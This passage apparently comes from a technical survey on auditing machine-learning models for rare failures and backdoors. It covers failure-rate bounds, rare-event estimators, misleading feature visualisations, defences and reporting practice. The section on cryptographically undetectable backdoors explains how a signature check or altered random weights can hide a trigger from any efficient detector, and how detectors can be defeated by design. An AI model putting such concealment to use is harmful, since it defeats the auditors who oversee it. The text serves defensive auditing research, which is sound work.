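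Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of containing a backdoor, and a scanner that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the scanner detects 88% of such backdoors, as Microsoft's did for backdoors with fixed outputs, the probability of a backdoor falls to 0.06 / 0.56 ≈ 11%. If it detects only 10%, the probability falls only to 47%.

### What random testing adds

Random prompts rarely reveal an unusual failure, but they can put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 random prompts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the model would still fail about 10,000 times in 10 million uses.

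In general, the limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. Lowering it to one failure in 10 million uses would take 30 million tests. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so a test on English questions gives little evidence of reliability on program code.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, warn that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study with no observed misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the same rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%.

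For an anomalous token, the developer can often estimate the failure rate directly. If the token occurs in two of every million prompts in the usage logs, and the model fails on half of those, the developer can expect about ten failures in 10 million prompts. The rate is harder to estimate for failures that depend on a whole prompt, since the same prompt may never occur twice.

### Turning a search into an estimate

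*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate a failure's probability when random sampling would almost certainly miss it. A failure has a probability only relative to a distribution of inputs, so the paper's definition requires one, along with an exact rule for what counts as a failure.

One of their approaches, importance sampling, corrects for the fact that a search favours failing inputs. If p(x) is the probability of an input in the original distribution and q(x) its probability in the search, then

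P(failure) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose only one prompt fails, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ in the original distribution and 10⁻² in the search. Each time it turns up, it counts as 10⁻⁶ of a failure, and since it turns up once in 100 draws, the average is the correct 10⁻⁸.

An ordinary optimiser doesn't provide q(x), so Wu and Hilton turned GCG, the greedy token-swapping algorithm, into a random walk. At each step, the program uses the gradient to propose a new token at one position, then accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes each prompt appear in proportion to

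p(x) exp(z(x)/T)

where z(x) is the score of the unwanted output and T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. They call this Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS). A simpler version, ITGIS, chooses the token at each position independently.

Neither method works unless it finds a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A search could therefore find nothing even though the probability isn't zero.

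Their second approach, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), does not use a search. It takes the final activation vectors from random inputs and splits each into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the unwanted output. This assumes that the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that QLD only guarantees that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition, so its estimates can be biased.

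Wu and Hilton tested the methods on small language models with one, two and four layers, using eight distributions of random tokens. The "failures" were single output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They obtained the true probabilities from 4.3 billion samples per model and distribution, while each method could run the model only about 65,536 times. If p is the true probability and r the estimate, the loss is

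p/r − ln(p/r) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate and punishes underestimates more than overestimates. The table gives the average loss. The baseline is the best single number to guess for every token.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching worked better than extrapolating from activations, but even the best methods were imprecise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An auditor of a real model wouldn't have those probabilities, but might be able to fit the curve to more common failures instead.

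### Forecasting from small tests

A model's replies usually involve chance, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of prompts and forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one prompt in n has a higher elicitation probability. The forecast assumes that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, so −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. Two more increases bring it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so one prompt in 100,000 should exceed 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%. The method fits a line to the ten highest values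 rather than to two points, so a few unusual prompts can noticeably change the forecast.

In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tested for these requests, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only those with the highest probabilities, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases.

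Many small risks can also add up. If each of 10,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Jones, Tong and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts a model receives in use. People trying to misuse a model change their prompts when the first ones fail, so their prompts may soon differ from the test set.

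ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, estimates how often a model fails on one prompt or a fixed set of prompts. It applies to a failure that fine-tuning has made rare, and needs the model from before the fine-tuning (M) as well as the one after it (N). The program samples each next token u from a distribution that reverses the change:

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α[log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z

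Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula gives the fine-tuned model at α = −1 and the original at α = 0, and higher values move further in the same direction until failures are common. ALE measures the failure rate at one of these higher values and uses the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how quickly the rate changes with α. It then extrapolates back to the model in use, on the assumption that the logarithm of the rate is linear in α.

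In one case, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret strings without revealing anything through its running time. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. In 37 of 41 test cases, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. ALE could estimate rates down to about 10⁻⁵ with about 1,000 labelled attempts, while direct measurement can require hundreds of thousands.

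The extrapolation is sensitive to errors in the slope. If the log rate rose by 2 per unit of α, going from α = 4.5 to α = −1 would divide the rate by e¹¹ ≈ 60,000, and a 10% error in the slope would change the answer by a factor of three. Reichherzer and colleagues also calculate an importance-sampling estimate from the same attempts. This estimate is more accurate for short expressions, which fail in only one way, but can be far off for longer code, because the altered model doesn't always produce every kind of failure.

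In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. Their program periodically shifts computation to unfinished replies that, based on the model's internal vectors, seem more likely to end in failure. All these estimators need the failure to be defined in advance, so they can estimate how often a fault occurs once a search has found it, but they can't replace the search.

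### When the internal evidence misleads

Input optimisation can produce pictures that are unrelated to what a network normally does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks to demonstrate this in *Don't trust your eyes*. In one, they took a unit that responded to feathers, a unit that responded to donuts, and a small classifier that distinguished photographs from optimised pictures. They connected these to a new unit that copied the feather unit for photographs and the donut unit for optimised pictures. Optimising a picture for the new unit would produce a donut, although the unit responded to feathers in ordinary photographs.

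They did the same for all the units in the last layer of Inception-V1, and could make the optimised pictures show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick, which needed no classifier, added units that were inactive on natural images and switched on only at the extreme activations that optimisation reaches. In ResNet-50, this made the optimised pictures for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

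These networks were designed to deceive, so the researchers also checked an unaltered Inception-V1. If an optimised picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, optimised pictures and photographs of the same class produced activations about as different as those of photographs from unrelated classes. The activations became more similar only in the last third.

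Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the inputs with the highest and lowest activation aren't enough to predict a unit's response to other inputs. Two units can share the same highest- and lowest-activation pictures, while one responds strongly to nearly everything else and the other hardly responds. The proof covers neural networks in general, but it is a worst-case result, so real units may be more predictable.

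This objection applies more strongly to explanations and to searches that find nothing than to confirmed anomalies. If an optimised input makes the model fail, the failure is real even if the network processes that input in an unusual way. But an auditor who sees only harmless pictures can't conclude that the network is harmless. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such pictures to explore a network, not to confirm what it does.

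### Backdoors that no efficient search can detect

In *Neural Cleanse* and similar work, researchers hoped that a backdoor would leave some trace. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a backdoor need not leave one, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their first theorem applies to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions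 exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

An auditor who could inspect the weights might still notice the signature check. The second theorem covers this case, but only for certain simple networks. One type computes

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where training sets the weights wᵢ and the vectors gᵢ are random. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector to any x shifts each product gᵢ · x by about one half. This reverses the sign of every cosine and so changes the answer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient program can distinguish this network from a clean one, even with the weights and training data. A similar result for a simple network of another type relies on a different hardness assumption.

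The method of Tran and colleagues, which looks for a direction in which poisoned activations stand out, must therefore fail on these networks. More generally, an attacker can defeat activation-based detectors by designing a model with them in mind.

The second theorem doesn't cover large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether its backdoors can survive further training. Anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can also easily copy the hidden key by subtracting one from the other. But the results mean that no efficient search can certify every model from an untrusted supplier as clean.

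### How defenders have responded

One response is to judge each input instead of the whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an attacker must make a function give a wrong answer on a randomly chosen trigger while changing almost none of its other answers. The defender must then decide whether a given input is the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can win if the attacker changes few enough answers relative to the function's complexity. An efficient defence exists for some classes of function, including any class that a program can learn efficiently. No efficient defence works for the whole class of functions that circuits of moderate size can compute, again under cryptographic assumptions.

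Another response is to remove backdoors without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. It gives the example of a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one chooses a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. This takes three calls, so the answer is wrong at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many values of u is almost always right, even if the program is wrong when asked for x + y directly.

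The same idea works for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. Most uses of a language model have no comparable rule, because the right reply to one prompt doesn't follow from the replies to other prompts chosen at random.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only poison the training data. It argues that if training can teach a model the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard to learn can't be planted this way. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The result doesn't cover the 2022 backdoors, whose attacker changes the network or its random numbers directly. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger,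 which is what a search is meant to find.

### Does covering more of the network help?

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) applies this idea to neural networks through neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the DeepXplore program optimises inputs both to make several networks disagree and to activate new neurons. The disagreement reveals possible errors without anyone labelling the correct answer.

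Ordinary test sets can leave many neurons inactive. The standard 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. DeepXplore took such differences in coverage as a sign that neuron coverage measures how thorough a test is.

TensorFuzz, a program Odena and Goodfellow introduced in 2018, compares whole activation vectors instead of single neurons. It randomly changes inputs and keeps each new input whose activation vector is far enough from all earlier ones. This is similar to looking for outliers in a clustering, except that TensorFuzz keeps generating new inputs.

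High coverage doesn't guarantee a thorough test, though. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and reports that unusual behaviour still appeared after coverage reached 100%. This can happen because neuron coverage treats each neuron separately. Two inputs can be enough to switch on each of a thousand neurons at least once, but those neurons have about 10³⁰¹ possible on/off combinations.

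In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term for neuron coverage to methods that generate test inputs. They found that higher coverage tended to go with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a less balanced set of predictions. One plausible reason is that the optimiser has to trade off activating neurons against causing errors.

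Coverage can still be useful for deciding what to test next, particularly if all the tests so far produce similar activations. Using it to measure reliability requires evidence that tests with higher coverage find more faults in the kind of model under test. Coverage of a vocabulary is easier to interpret, because testing 90% of the tokens leaves exactly 10% untested.

### What to report

A statement such as "we searched for anomalous inputs and found none" is almost impossible to judge without knowing the exact version of the model, what access the searchers had, and which inputs the search could reach. For an optimised search, these details include the target, the allowed tokens, the prompt length, the number of restarts and the total number of model runs. For clustering, they include the layer, the settings and the rule for choosing candidates.

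The report should also give the full behavioural test, with its prompts, temperature and pass mark, because different definitions of an anomaly gave counts for Llama 2 that differed more than 200-fold. It should state how many candidates the searchers tested and how many failed, next to the failure rate on ordinary inputs. If they tried several tests or targets, they should list them all, including those that found nothing. Otherwise, readers can't tell how many failures to expect by chance.

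If a search finds nothing, researchers can support that result by running the same procedure on models with planted faults and reporting the recall for each kind of fault. Any claim about how often users will see a failure needs a separate estimate that states the source of the prompts and a margin of error.

A useful report on GPT-2 might describe how the searchers asked the model to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens, using three wordings of the request at temperature 0. It might list the tokens that failed with all three wordings and give the number that failed with only one or two. It might also include that 3,000 random prompts from the usage logs produced no failures, which puts the failure rate for such prompts below about 0.1%, and that nobody tested combinations of tokens. With the prompts, code and random seeds, another team could repeat the search or extend it to the inputs it left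 out.
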